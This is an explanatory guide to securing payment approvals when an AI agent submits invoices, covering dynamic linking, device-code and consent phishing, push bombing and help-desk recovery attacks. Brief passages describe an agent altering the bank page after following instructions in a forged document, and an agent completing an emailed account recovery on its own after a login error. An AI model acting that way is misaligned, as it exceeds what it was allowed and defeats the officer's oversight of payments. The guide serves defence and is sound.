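The agreed text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps dynamic linking, which requires elements that link a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. The requirement also applies when the order comes through a payment initiation service, a company that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank. It would therefore apply to an agent that used such a service.

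The details are less certain, because the EBA has a year from entry into force to draft new technical standards, including new exemptions. Banks may not require customers to own a smartphone for strong authentication, unless the customer agreed to a service that works only through a mobile app. This change already affects how banks can show a payment to the customer.

### Building a linked approval

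A security key signs whatever challenge the server sends, so the bank can make the challenge depend on the payment. One way to do this takes seven steps:

1. The agent submits the payment, and the server saves it with the status "pending". Nobody can edit a saved payment, so a correction creates a new one.
2. The server writes the payment in one fixed form and adds an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
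3. It hashes this text with SHA-256.
4. It shows the officer the saved payment and requests a signature, with the digest as the challenge.
5. When the signature arrives, the server hashes the saved text again and compares the result with the signed challenge. It also checks the expiry time, the signature, the origin and the flags.
6. In one database step, it changes the status from "pending" to "used". If the status was no longer "pending", it stops.
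7. It carries out the saved payment and ignores any amount or account number that arrived with the approval.

For the €4,800 payment, the text might look like this, with invented values:

```
version=1
operation=credit_transfer
user=finance-officer
from_account=COMPANY-MAIN
to_account=SUPPLIER-4417
amount_cents=480000
currency=EUR
execute_on=2026-12-04
add_to_trusted_payees=no
nonce=7c1e90b2...
expires=1796378580
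```

The fixed form matters because a hash function works on the exact characters it receives. "4,800.00" and "4800" are the same amount but give different digests, so the server would refuse a valid approval. Writing the amount in whole cents avoids this problem.

The opposite mistake, giving two different payments the same digest, is more dangerous because an approval for one would also work for the other. This can happen if a developer joins the amount and account number without field names or separators. An amount of 4800 and an account number of 0123 give "48000123", and so do an amount of 480 and an account number of 00123. Putting named fields on separate lines prevents this, provided the server rejects line breaks inside a value. Otherwise, a supplier's name could contain a line break followed by `amount_cents`, which would add a second amount line.

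European law requires the approval to be linked to the amount and the payee, but a builder should include every detail that changes what the operation does. In this example, the text also specifies the paying account and the date, and it includes a statement that the approval does not make the supplier a trusted payee. It identifies the payee by account number because two companies can have similar names and an attacker can put any name on an invoice.

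The nonce gives two identical payments on the same day different digests, so one approval cannot be used for both. It also makes the challenge unpredictable, as WebAuthn requires, so nobody can collect the officer's signature before the bank has issued the request.

### The €4,800 payment, and five ways to change it

The agent submits the payment at 10:01, and the server sets the expiry to 10:03. The officer reads the amount and account number, types the PIN and touches the key at 10:01:40. Because the challenge is the digest of the payment, the signature covers the amount and account number, even though neither reaches the key.

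The table shows what happens if somebody tries to use this approval for anything else. The digests are invented and shortened.

| What somebody tries with the approval | Digest of the payment | Bank's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €4,800 to account 4417 at 10:02 | 3fa2… | Pays |
| Send the same approval again | 3fa2… | Refuses, because the status is "used" |
| Send it for the first time at 10:04 | 3fa2… | Refuses, because it has expired |
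| Raise the amount to €48,000 | b07e… | Refuses, because the digests differ |
| Change the account to 9902 | 61d4… | Refuses, because the digests differ |
| Split it into five payments of €960 | Five new digests | Refuses all five |

Changing one digit of the amount produces an unrelated digest, and no known method can find a second payment with the same digest. An attacker has a better chance of finding a fault in the code around the hash. The most common fault is probably that the server checks the approval correctly but then pays the amount in the latest request. To avoid this, step 7 uses only the saved payment.

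The server may also crash after step 6 but before the money leaves. When it restarts, it has to finish the saved payment without asking the officer again or paying twice.

If the bank keeps the text, the client data, the authenticator data and the signature, it can later prove which payment the officer's key signed.

### What you see is what you sign

None of these checks would catch a payment that was wrong before the officer signed it. Suppose malware in the browser submits a payment of €48,000 to a thief's account, then alters the bank's page to show €4,800 going to the supplier. The officer approves what is on the screen, but the key signs the digest of the €48,000 payment the server saved, so every check passes.

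Security engineers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". The officer cannot read a digest, so they have to trust the software that displays the page. An agent that controls the browser can alter the page just as the malware can, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in a forged document.

European law requires banks to protect the integrity of the information the payer sees throughout authentication (Article 5). For phones and other multi-purpose devices, Article 9 requires separated secure execution environments and a way to ensure that nobody has altered the software or device, but it does not require a separate screen.

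The officer needs a trusted display, a screen whose contents the software being checked cannot change. Engineers have tried several ways to provide one.

Some banks give customers a small card reader with its own screen and keypad. In the simpler design, the customer inserts the bank card, types the PIN, the amount and the payee's account number, and enters the resulting code on the bank's page. Malware on the computer cannot change what the customer types into the reader, but it can change the account number on the page the customer copies it from. Other readers scan a pattern on the bank's page and show the amount and account number on their own screen before producing a code. This saves typing, but the customer has to compare the reader's screen with the invoice rather than the page.

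These codes are much shorter than a digital signature. European rules allow at most five failed attempts in a row before the bank blocks further ones, so someone guessing a random six-digit code has at most a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of success. This level of protection is adequate for a payment that expires within minutes.

The first version of WebAuthn, in 2019, included a more convenient extension that let a website send a short text, such as "Pay €4,800 to account 4417", to the authenticator. The authenticator would display the text and include it in the signed data. The second version dropped this extension in 2021, after browsers had not implemented it. Most security keys have no screen, so few people could have used it anyway.

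Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C specification, moves the display from the authenticator to the browser. The browser opens its own window showing the amount, the payee and the card or account to be charged. It adds these details to the client data, so the signature covers them. A malicious web page cannot change that window, but malware that controls the browser can. The specification originated in online shopping and identifies the payee by name or web address. A bank that used it for transfers would still have to put the payee's account number into the challenge, and the window would not necessarily show it.

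Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced in 2018, came closest to a trusted display on ordinary phones. An app sent text to the phone's secure hardware, which took over the screen to display it. The user confirmed by pressing a physical button, and the phone signed the text with a key reserved for this purpose. Even malware that had taken over Android could not alter the text. But phone makers had to build in support, and app developers had to write a separate process for the few phones that had it. Google later deprecated the feature because of low adoption.

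A linked signature is still useful without a trusted display. It stops every change made after the officer approves, and it leaves a record an auditor can check. But the security key recommended for the officer has no screen, and the bank's page appears on the same computer the agent uses. For payments to new suppliers, the company should ask its bank for a reader that shows the amount and the complete account number. Comparing them takes little effort at one such payment a day.

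### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The most recent European fraud statistics come from a December 2025 report by the EBA and the European Central Bank. Fraudsters took €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023 (EBA, 2025). Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, which implies a total transaction value of roughly €210 trillion. At that rate, the expected loss on a €4,800 payment would be about ten cents. The expected loss on the officer's payment is surely higher, because the average includes many routine transfers between parties that know each other.

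The EBA and ECB conclude that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed to prevent, especially with cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) describes card payments as far less vulnerable when banks apply strong authentication. The summary also says that card fraud was 17 times higher for some cross-border payments, depending on the recipient's location. European law cannot impose strong authentication on sellers elsewhere, which may explain part of that gap. Cross-border payments also differ in other ways, so the factor of 17 does not measure the effect of strong authentication.

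Some figures seem to point the other way. Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report*, a blog post from a software vendor, notes that the report also found higher fraud rates among payments with strong authentication. This can happen even if the check works well, because banks may skip it for payments that look safe. Imagine 9,000 routine payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and 1,000 unusual ones, of which 2% would be fraudulent without a check. The bank checks only the unusual ones, and the check stops half of the fraud:

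| | Payments | Frauds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, no check | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Unusual, checked | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The checked payments have ten times the fraud rate of the others, although the check prevented ten frauds. A fair comparison would need similar payments with and without the check.

The published rates also don't separate the effect of dynamic linking from that of the rest of strong authentication. A lower rate could come from the second factor alone, so the case for linking rests mainly on the attacks it prevents by design.

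More than half of the losses came from credit transfers, the kind of payment the officer makes. The exact amount is unclear because the law firm A&O Shearman has published two figures. Its *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives €2.5 billion, or 60% of the total, and its *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €2.2 billion, or 52%.

The joint report also found that fraudsters increasingly manipulate payers into making the payment themselves. Dynamic linking offers little protection against this. If a forged invoice deceives the officer, the screen shows the right amount and the thief's real account number, the officer approves both, and the signature is valid. Such a payment can count as both strongly authenticated and fraudulent in the statistics.

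A check on the payee's name can catch some of these cases. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the payer enters with the account holder's name before sending a euro transfer. If an invoice gives a real supplier's name but a thief's account number, the payer should then get a warning, unless the thief has opened an account under a similar name. The new regulation extends this check to all credit transfers 27 months after it enters into force.

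It also delays any increase a customer makes to a spending limit by app or phone, for four hours by default. A fraudster who has talked someone into raising the limit has to keep them convinced for that long.

Refunds will not help the officer's company much. According to the Portugal Brief, the new right to a refund covers consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank. The company is not a consumer, and a forged invoice comes from someone posing as a supplier. Before approving a first payment, the officer should therefore call the supplier to confirm the account number, using a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

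## Approving on a second device, and how approvals are phished

The officer may be away from the device where a payment begins. The agent may run on a rented server that has no screen, or submit an invoice while the officer is on a train. The bank can then ask for a decoupled approval, which the officer gives on a different device, such as a phone. Software on the officer's computer cannot alter the phone's screen. But the request shown there began on another device, so the officer has to judge whether it is genuine.

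### Three ways to ask on a phone

Push approval is the simplest second-device method. After someone enters a password on a computer, the login server sends a notification to an app on the account owner's phone, and the owner taps "Approve" or "Deny".

Denniss (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Grant*, standardised a second method, the device authorization grant, for equipment without a proper keyboard, such as televisions and printers:

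1. The television asks the login server for access and receives a short user code and a long secret device code.
2. It displays the user code and a web address.
3. The user opens that address on a phone or computer, types the code, logs in and agrees.
4. Meanwhile, the television keeps asking the server, using the device code, whether the user has agreed. Once they have, the server sends it an access token and often a refresh token.

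The user code has to be short enough to type. *Security Considerations*, a page from an online guide to OAuth, calculates that eight characters from a set of 20 give about 34.6 bits of randomness, or 25.6 billion possible codes. It recommends limiting how fast anyone can try them. This limit stops guessing, but not an attacker who requests a valid code and persuades somebody else to type it.

In the third method, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the user copies nothing. An application that knows the user's identifier sends a request directly to the login server, which contacts the user on a registered device. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard, let the application describe exactly what it wants. For the €4,800 payment, the agent's request might contain these invented values, shown here without the encoding that a real request needs:

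```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1

scope=openid
login_hint=finance-officer
binding_message=K742
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "amount": "4800.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "to_account": "SUPPLIER-4417"
}]
```

The login server can show the amount and account number on the officer's phone. If the officer approves, the server can issue a token that records the same details, and the payment service can refuse any payment that differs from them. The `binding_message` is a short text meant to appear on both screens, so that a user who can see both can check that they belong to the same transaction. CIBA lets the login server decide how the user proves their identity, so the server may ask for a passkey or accept a single tap. Login providers such as Auth0 now offer CIBA so that people can approve AI agents' actions.

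### The missing link between the devices

*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026) gives the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF's) guidance on all three methods. They find the same weakness in each: whoever approves a request may not have started it, and no technical mechanism lets the two devices authenticate each other. An attacker can start a request and invent a reason for it, leaving only the user's judgment to prevent approval.

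| Method | Who can start a request? | What brings it to the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Push approval | Usually anyone with the user's password | A notification |
| Device authorization grant | Anyone who can request a code from the login server | A code that the user copies |
| CIBA | Anyone who can get a registered application to ask for that user | A notification, an email or a text message |

The fault is in the design, so careful programming alone does not remove it. Kasselman and colleagues cite mathematical analyses of two related protocols that found the same attack in both. In theory, a "careful user" who checks where each request comes from could prevent the attack in one of the protocols, but Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that even well-trained users may be unable to tell a well-made attack from a legitimate request.

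Their main advice is that users should decline any request they did not start or expect. A television owner can follow this rule easily, but the officer can't, because the agent starts the requests and may do so at any time.

### Device code phishing

In device code phishing, the attacker requests a login code, as a television would when its owner signs in. The attacker sends the code to the victim with a false explanation, and the victim enters it on the real login page. The login server then gives the tokens to the attacker's software.

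Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) made the method widely known in February 2025. The group Microsoft calls Storm-2372 had been active since August 2024. It sent fake Microsoft Teams meeting invitations that led people to enter the attacker's code, then used the captured tokens to get into their accounts. According to H-ISAC (2025), the health sector's organisation for sharing security warnings, the targets included governments, charities, and defense, telecommunications, health and energy organisations on three continents and in the Middle East. Microsoft had medium confidence in a link to Russia. It found no vulnerability in its own code, and the attack did not need one because the login worked as the standard describes.

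By 2026 ordinary criminals could rent the technique. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a phishing service that quickly became one of the largest. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that the service launched in February and compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, mostly in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, India and France. SpyCloud, which helped with the takedown, had data on over 8,700 compromised accounts (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, *See No EvilTokens*, 2026), which suggests a similar scale.

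EvilTokens also included an AI assistant that searched stolen mailboxes for supplier invoices, talk of wire transfers and people who could move money, such as the finance officer. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) lists wholesale distribution, construction, financial services, real estate, higher education and healthcare as the sectors with the most victims. Once inside, some attackers created inbox rules to hide their own correspondence. Others registered a new device in the victim's name, sometimes within ten minutes.

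In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites, and London police arrested two men, later releasing them on bail. In *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, Roberts (2026) reports that EvilTokens' operators had collected about $1.1 million in cryptocurrency from over 700 addresses. This money looks like customers' fees, so the victims' losses could be much larger.

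Vendors' counts of attempts also rose steeply. *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026) counted over 50,000 campaigns between March and early May. Okta's *Device code phishing* cites a fifteenfold rise in attacks on Microsoft 365 users during the year, and signs that some criminals had switched from fake login-relay pages to device codes. These counts come from companies that sell protection, and each depends on what the company treats as one campaign or attack.

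The attacks continued after the takedown. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports that in November the security company Huntress traced 468 rogue devices to a single operation that had compromised 326 accounts at 305 organisations. The officer would have recognised another wave that month. ThreatRoundup's *Payment Lures Trick Microsoft 365 Users Into Typing the Attacker’s Code* (2026) describes emails whose "payment advice" attachments led to a fake document page that told readers to enter a code on Microsoft's real site.

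### Why a real login page and a passkey did not help

In device code phishing, the victim logs in on the real domain, so a passkey's defense against impostor sites does not help. mjg59 points out in *Making unphishable 2FA phishable* that the passkey check succeeds as it should. The signature and the login are both genuine, but the tokens go to the attacker, and the passkey's signature does not cover where the tokens are sent.

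RFC 9470's checks on the strength and age of a login don't help either. If the officer uses a security key to approve an attacker's code at 10:02, the attacker's token can correctly record a strong login at 10:02. Binding the token to the device that requested it doesn't help much, since that device belongs to the attacker. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this mainly because it makes stolen tokens harder to resell.

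An approval tied to one exact payment would limit the damage. A thief could still send the officer a request to pay €48,000 to an unknown bank account, but the officer would see the amount and the recipient before agreeing, and the approval would not give the thief access to the mailbox or release a second payment. A device code login usually grants general access to an account, so there is no single transaction to display.

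### Consent phishing and the Salesforce thefts

Consent phishing also uses a real login page, but the user is tricked into granting access to a hostile application. The page lists the permissions the application would receive, such as reading the user's email and files. If the user agrees, the application receives its own tokens and never needs the password.

In June 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described how callers posing as IT support had stolen data from companies that used Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The callers talked employees through Salesforce's page for connecting outside applications and had them enter a device code. Entering it authorized the thieves' altered version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for exporting records in bulk. Google knew of about 20 affected organisations at the time, and later disclosed that thieves had taken business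 contact details from one of its own Salesforce systems that month.

In two later thefts, attackers did not need to deceive the customers' employees. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, to reach data at more than 700 organisations. In November 2025, Salesforce revoked the tokens of applications made by the software company Gainsight after suspicious activity. Google counted more than 200 Salesforce systems that might have been affected. The customers had approved genuine applications, and the tokens later leaked from the applications' makers or their systems, so more care on the consent page would not have protected them.

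A password reset may leave all of these grants in place, because the application uses its refresh token, not the password, to get new access tokens. Whether a reset cancels the refresh token depends on the login service and on how the user logged in. Access through a registered device can also survive a reset. In the November 2026 campaign, the attackers used phished tokens to register devices and obtain a long-lived credential for each. Deleting the device ended that access, but resetting the victim's password did not.

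The owner or an administrator therefore has to remove the application's grant and revoke its tokens, as well as change any leaked password. If the officer had approved a malicious "invoice assistant" in March and changed passwords in April, the application could still be reading invoices in May.

### Repeated push requests and number matching

Push approval is open to a cruder attack called push bombing. An attacker who already has the password repeatedly tries to log in, and each attempt sends a prompt to the owner's phone. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an administrator who wakes at night to a stream of prompts and accidentally approves one while trying to stop them.

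Uber suffered such an attack in September 2022. According to Uber, the attacker probably bought a contractor's password after malware infected their personal device. The contractor did not approve the first login requests but eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and internal tools, and downloaded company messages and information from the finance team's invoice management tool. A person claiming responsibility said they had also messaged the contractor, posing as Uber's IT department, to explain the prompts.

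Number matching makes accidental approvals much less likely because the user must type a number shown on the login page into their phone before the approval counts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended it in October 2022 for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant authentication, and Microsoft began requiring it for push approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

The evidence for the effect of number matching is mostly indirect. Microsoft said in 2022 that about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, if an attacker had the passwords of 1,000 employees and sent each of them one prompt, about ten would approve it. If those ten instead had to enter a two-digit number and guessed at random, each would have about a 1 in 100 chance of getting it right, so the expected number of approvals would fall from 10 to 0.1. Real users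 who didn't have the number would probably give up rather than guess, which would reduce approvals further.

The estimate no longer holds if someone tells the user the number. Uber's attacker was reportedly in contact with the contractor and could have sent it in the same message. A fake page that relays the real login can also display the number. Number matching ties the phone to the screen where the login began, even if that screen belongs to an attacker. It works well against careless or exhausted approvals, which become more common when people see too many prompts, but poorly against an attacker with a convincing story.

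### Weighing the defenses

Kasselman and colleagues require anyone building a cross-device login to assess its risks first, and advise against building one if those risks can't be reduced enough. Their guidance covers 17 practical measures and the limits of each. The measures differ greatly in what they can stop.

Disabling unused login flows gives the most protection for the least effort. If nobody in the officer's company logs in with device codes, an administrator can block them, and a phished code then yields no tokens. Microsoft recommends this wherever possible. If meeting-room equipment needs device codes, IntelFusions recommends allowing them only for that equipment's accounts. An exception for all staff would still let the officer approve an attacker's code.

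Proximity checks address this weakness by confirming that the phone is near the computer. When someone logs in on a computer with a passkey on their phone, the computer shows a QR code. The phone scans it and sends out an encrypted Bluetooth message, which the computer must receive for the login to continue. An attacker in another country can email the QR code to a victim, but the attacker's computer is too far away to receive the message. According to the guidance, this is the best protection for logins across two devices.

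Other measures of distance are less reliable. Two devices in the same room are often on different networks, such as Wi-Fi and mobile data, and an attacker can imitate the victim's location. No proximity check can work between the officer's phone and an agent in a data centre. The bank could instead accept CIBA requests only from software with the agent's registered key, much as the guidance suggests limiting these flows to trusted devices. This would keep strangers from sending the officer prompts, but an agent that has misread an invoice could still send one.

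Short expiry used to be more useful. If an attacker emails a ten-minute code to thousands of people overnight, it expires before most of them read it. EvilTokens got around this by requesting a fresh code only when the victim opened the page. Builders should still keep codes short-lived, because doing so takes little effort and stops less capable attackers, but they shouldn't expect it to stop the main phishing services. Making codes single-use has a similar limit, since the service could request a new code for every victim.

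**Showing the origin and the action** gives the user something to judge. A prompt should name the application and device that want access and explain what will happen if the user agrees. "Decline" should be at least as easy to find as "Approve". The officer's phone might show:

> Your invoice agent wants to pay €4,800 to account SUPPLIER-4417. The company has never paid this account before.

This is far better than "Approve sign-in?", but a caller can explain away even an accurate prompt. In one of the guidance's examples, a fraudster posing as a bank triggers several payments and asks the customer to reject them, which leads the customer to trust the caller. The fraudster then triggers another payment and says it will move the money to a safe new account. The customer approves it, even though every prompt may have been accurate.

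**Administrator consent** lets employees request outside applications but gives those applications no access until an administrator approves them. This would stop many hostile applications, and in September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from authorizing applications that their company had not installed. Administrator consent is weaker against device code phishing because the attacker can request access in the name of a trusted application. In the November 2026 campaign, the victims approved a login for Microsoft's own Authentication Broker, so a rule about other companies' applications would probably not have applied. Administrator consent also does not protect tokens stolen from the maker of an approved application, as in the Drift case.

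The server can also make requests harder to start. Limiting the number of prompts per user and per application hinders push bombing and mass requests, though one well-timed prompt can still succeed. CIBA has an optional secret code that the user must give the application before the server will send a prompt. The guidance also recommends requiring a phishing-resistant login on the first device before it can trigger a request on the second. That stops an attacker who has only a username or a password, but not a thief who has copied the cookie of a logged-in session, so the bank would still need the officer to check the payment details.

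For a payment to a new supplier, the officer could treat the notification as a reminder and open the bank's app from the phone's home screen to find the pending payment. This avoids links and codes in messages, but a false payment submitted by the agent or a thief would appear in the same list, so the officer still has to compare the payment with the invoice and confirm the account number with the supplier.

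### Signs in the logs

An approved phishing request appears in the login log as a success, so a search for failed logins will miss it. These signs are more useful, especially in combination:

| What the log shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A device code login by someone who has never used one | Device code phishing |
| An approval in one country, followed by use of the token from a new address in another | The tokens went to someone else's device |
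| A new device registration soon after such a login | The attacker is securing lasting access |
| New inbox rules that move or hide messages | The attacker is concealing correspondence |
| Many denied or unanswered prompts, then an approval | Push bombing |
| Prompts to many users from one application within minutes | A mass request for approvals |
| A newly approved application that exports large amounts of data | Consent phishing |

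None of them is proof. The officer's own agent, for instance, may use a token in a data centre far from the office. Some EvilTokens customers registered a device within ten minutes, while others waited for hours, so an alert that covers only the first half hour would miss those who waited.

Most of the rogue devices in the November campaign had names that began with "MH-" followed by 16 hexadecimal characters, and they reported the same outdated version of Windows. Administrators can search for these details today, but an attacker can change a device name in seconds. A rule that detects an unusual login followed by a device registration will stay useful for longer.

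If the signs point to a successful attack, ThreatRoundup advises deleting the rogue devices before resetting passwords. The administrator should also revoke the account's sessions and refresh tokens, remove unrecognised applications, and delete the attacker's inbox rules. At the officer's company, someone should then check every recent change to a supplier's account number, since the attacker may have read the invoices and sent a convincing but false correction.

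## Account recovery and the help desk

An account is only as secure as the easiest way to replace its authenticator. Suppose the officer leaves a bag containing both security keys on a train. The company still has to pay its suppliers, so the bank needs a way to register a new key for someone who cannot use an old one. If an attacker gets through that process, the bank registers the attacker's key and accepts every later signature from it.

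Temoshok and colleagues call the replacement process "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". Part of the reason is that call centres are expensive, which pushes services towards cheaper and often less secure checks.

To take invented figures, suppose that over a year an attacker has a 0.1% chance of defeating the officer's security key, a 2% chance of getting in through an emailed recovery link and a 5% chance of persuading the help desk. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 7.0%. A perfect security key would reduce that total to 6.9%, while cutting the chance of persuading the help desk to 0.5% would reduce it to 2.6%.

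Recovering one account can also depend on access to another. The bank may email a recovery link to the officer's work mailbox, and the employer's help desk may reset the mailbox password after a phone call. The bank account is then no safer than the help desk's checks on callers, which the bank has never inspected.

### What each route proves

| Route | What success proves | Who else might succeed |
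|---|---|---|
| Emailed link or code | Access to the mailbox | A thief with a stolen mail session, or an agent that reads the mail |
| Code by text message or phone call | Control of the phone number | Someone who got the phone company to move the number to another SIM card |
| Saved backup code | Possession of the code | Anyone who finds the printout or file |
| Second authenticator | The same as a normal login with it | Someone who has stolen it and can unlock it |
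| Recovery contact | A person the owner chose passed on a code | Someone who deceives that person |
| Repeated identity check | A match with identity documents or a stored biometric | Someone with convincing forgeries |
| Support staff | An employee was satisfied | Someone who has found out the expected answers |

A second authenticator is the best of these, because the owner can log in normally and nobody has to make an exception. NIST tells services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication, which the officer had, but both were in the same bag.

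Backup codes work well if the owner keeps them offline. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 random bits in a code that the user saves, but only six digits in one that the service sends. A saved code has to withstand guessing for much longer because the user may keep it for years, whereas a texted code must expire within 10 minutes and an emailed one within 24 hours. The service must store saved codes only in hashed form, limit the number of guesses, and replace each code after use.

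Some services offer only these recovery routes. According to IDPro, an association for identity professionals, a Reddit user who has lost the password, the MFA devices and the backup codes permanently loses the account. That is acceptable for a discussion site, but a bank can't permanently lock a company out of its money.

Other services are too lenient. For *“We've Disabled MFA for You”* (2023), Amft, Höltervennhoff and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered MFA, then created accounts on 71 of them and tried to recover from a lost second factor. Many sites let them bypass MFA or switch it off with only access to the account's email address. On those sites, the second factor stopped an attacker who had only the password, but not one who also had access to the mailbox. The help pages often described a different procedure from the one the researchers encountered, so a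 company should test a supplier's recovery process for itself.

### NIST's recovery rules

The NIST guidelines set a minimum that depends on the account's assurance level and on identity proofing, which means comparing a person with official evidence such as a passport:

| Account | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | One recovery code, which the user saved, the service sent or a recovery contact received |
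| Level 2 | Two codes from different methods, or one code and a single-factor authenticator on the account, or repeated identity proofing |
| Level 3, with ordinary identity proofing | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, with the strictest identity proofing | A biometric match with a sample from an attended, in-person session |

A saved code and an emailed code together meet the two-code rule at level 2, but an emailed code and a texted code don't, because the service sent both.

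The third row is surprisingly weak. If the officer's account has a password, which counts as a single-factor authenticator, that password and an emailed code are enough to replace a hardware key that nobody can copy. Malware could get both by stealing saved passwords and a logged-in mail session. Temoshok and colleagues also say that nobody should be able to use one authentication factor to obtain an authenticator of a different factor, such as using a password to get a new list of backup codes. Requiring the emailed code as well technically satisfies that principle, but adds little protection if the same malware can read the mail. The bank should require more than the minimum to replace a key that releases payments.

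Replacing a forgotten password counts as adding an authenticator, not as recovery, if the user can still log in another way. The user has to log in at the highest level the account supports or the level at which the new authenticator will work, whichever is lower.

Services may also let support staff recover accounts, but only in addition to at least one of the standard methods and after a documented risk analysis. They must support at least two notification addresses per account and send notice of every recovery to all of them except postal addresses. They must also send a letter if the recovery is at level 3, or if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. Without that last rule, an intruder with access to the mailbox could receive the code and then delete the only warning.

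Reporting a lost authenticator is deliberately easier than recovering from the loss. The user needs only one factor to report it, and the service must then suspend or invalidate the authenticator promptly. Someone could abuse this to lock the officer out for a morning, but NIST considers that less serious in most cases than leaving a compromised authenticator active. The officer should therefore be able to have both keys suspended from the train, long before anyone registers new ones.

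### An agent that reads the mail

The officer's agent probably reads the work mailbox, where both invoices and emailed recovery codes arrive. If the agent can also open the bank's recovery page, it can complete a recovery that relies on email. It might do this when it is simply trying to pay an invoice, gets a login error, and treats "Forgot your password?" as the next step. The bank would record that the officer had recovered the account.

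Text messages have the same problem if the officer's phone copies them to the computer, as does a backup code in a notes file.

The simplest remedy is to have suppliers write to an invoice mailbox that the agent reads, and to send recovery messages and security notices to an address that it can't open. If the agent has to use the officer's main mailbox, a filter on the mail server can hide the bank's login messages from the agent, but it will miss them when the bank changes its sender address. The bank can help by refusing to let an emailed code replace the security key. It should also treat any change to a recovery address as a protected operation.

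### How attackers use help desks

Scattered Spider is a loosely organised criminal group known for deceiving help desks. Agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain describe its methods in the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint advisory updated in July 2025. The group targets large companies and the outside firms that run their help desks. It learns what a help desk requires for a reset and collects personal details about a suitable employee from social media, leaked databases and other sources. Then it impersonates that employee and asks the help desk to reset the password or move the MFA registration to another device. Once inside, it registers its own authenticators.

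The advisory recommends phishing-resistant authentication, which stops several of the group's other methods but can't stop this one if the help desk will register a new key for anyone who calls.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, blames such calls for an attack in August 2023. Its IT services supplier, Cognizant, had run its help desk for ten years. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff gave new passwords to a caller posing as an employee without checking the caller's identity. According to The Record's report on the complaint, Clorox's rules from January 2023 required help desk staff to send employees to a self-service verification tool or, if it was unavailable, to ask for their username and their manager's name.

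TechInformed reports further allegations that Cognizant's staff notified neither the employee nor the manager after the reset, and that they later reset the credentials of someone in Clorox's IT security team, which gave the attacker much broader access. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. Distribution Strategy Group's *Cognizant Fires Back as Clorox Blames IT Partner for $380 Million Cyberattack* says $49 million of this was the direct cost of repairing the damage.

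Cognizant disputes responsibility, saying that Clorox had hired it for a "narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed" (Carrier Management, 2025). Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the case continue. That ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's account is true.

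Even if the allegations are correct, following the fallback rule might not have helped much, because Scattered Spider collects details like a manager's name and a username before it calls.

An attack on the British retailer Co-op in April 2025 illustrates this weakness. Its digital chief, Rob Elsey, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers impersonated an employee and answered security questions correctly to get that employee's account reset. They began to misuse the account about an hour later. Co-op's monitoring detected the misuse within minutes, and the company prevented the ransomware from running. The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and Co-op needed about two weeks to restore its systems.

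### The attack on Marks & Spencer

Attackers had entered the systems of another British retailer, Marks & Spencer (M&S), eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, gave evidence on the same day as Elsey. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Norman says the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" of an individual whose details they had, and that the point of entry also involved a third party. M&S noticed the intrusion in the late afternoon of 19 April.

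Norman did not say who had believed the impersonator or which check had failed, so the M&S case is weaker evidence about help desks than Co-op's. Such attacks are hard for a company like M&S to prevent because about 50,000 people, including contractors, work on its systems, and an attacker has to deceive only one of them.

M&S shut down many systems to contain the attack. Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) reports that online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks. Norman told Parliament that each week without online sales cost about £10 million in profit, and estimated the total lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

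The annual results came close to that estimate. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, and the second figure includes £100 million from insurers. Without the insurance money, the fall would have been £309.7 million. Taxes and food sales also changed that year, so the close match may be partly a coincidence. M&S lists another £131.3 million in attack costs separately.

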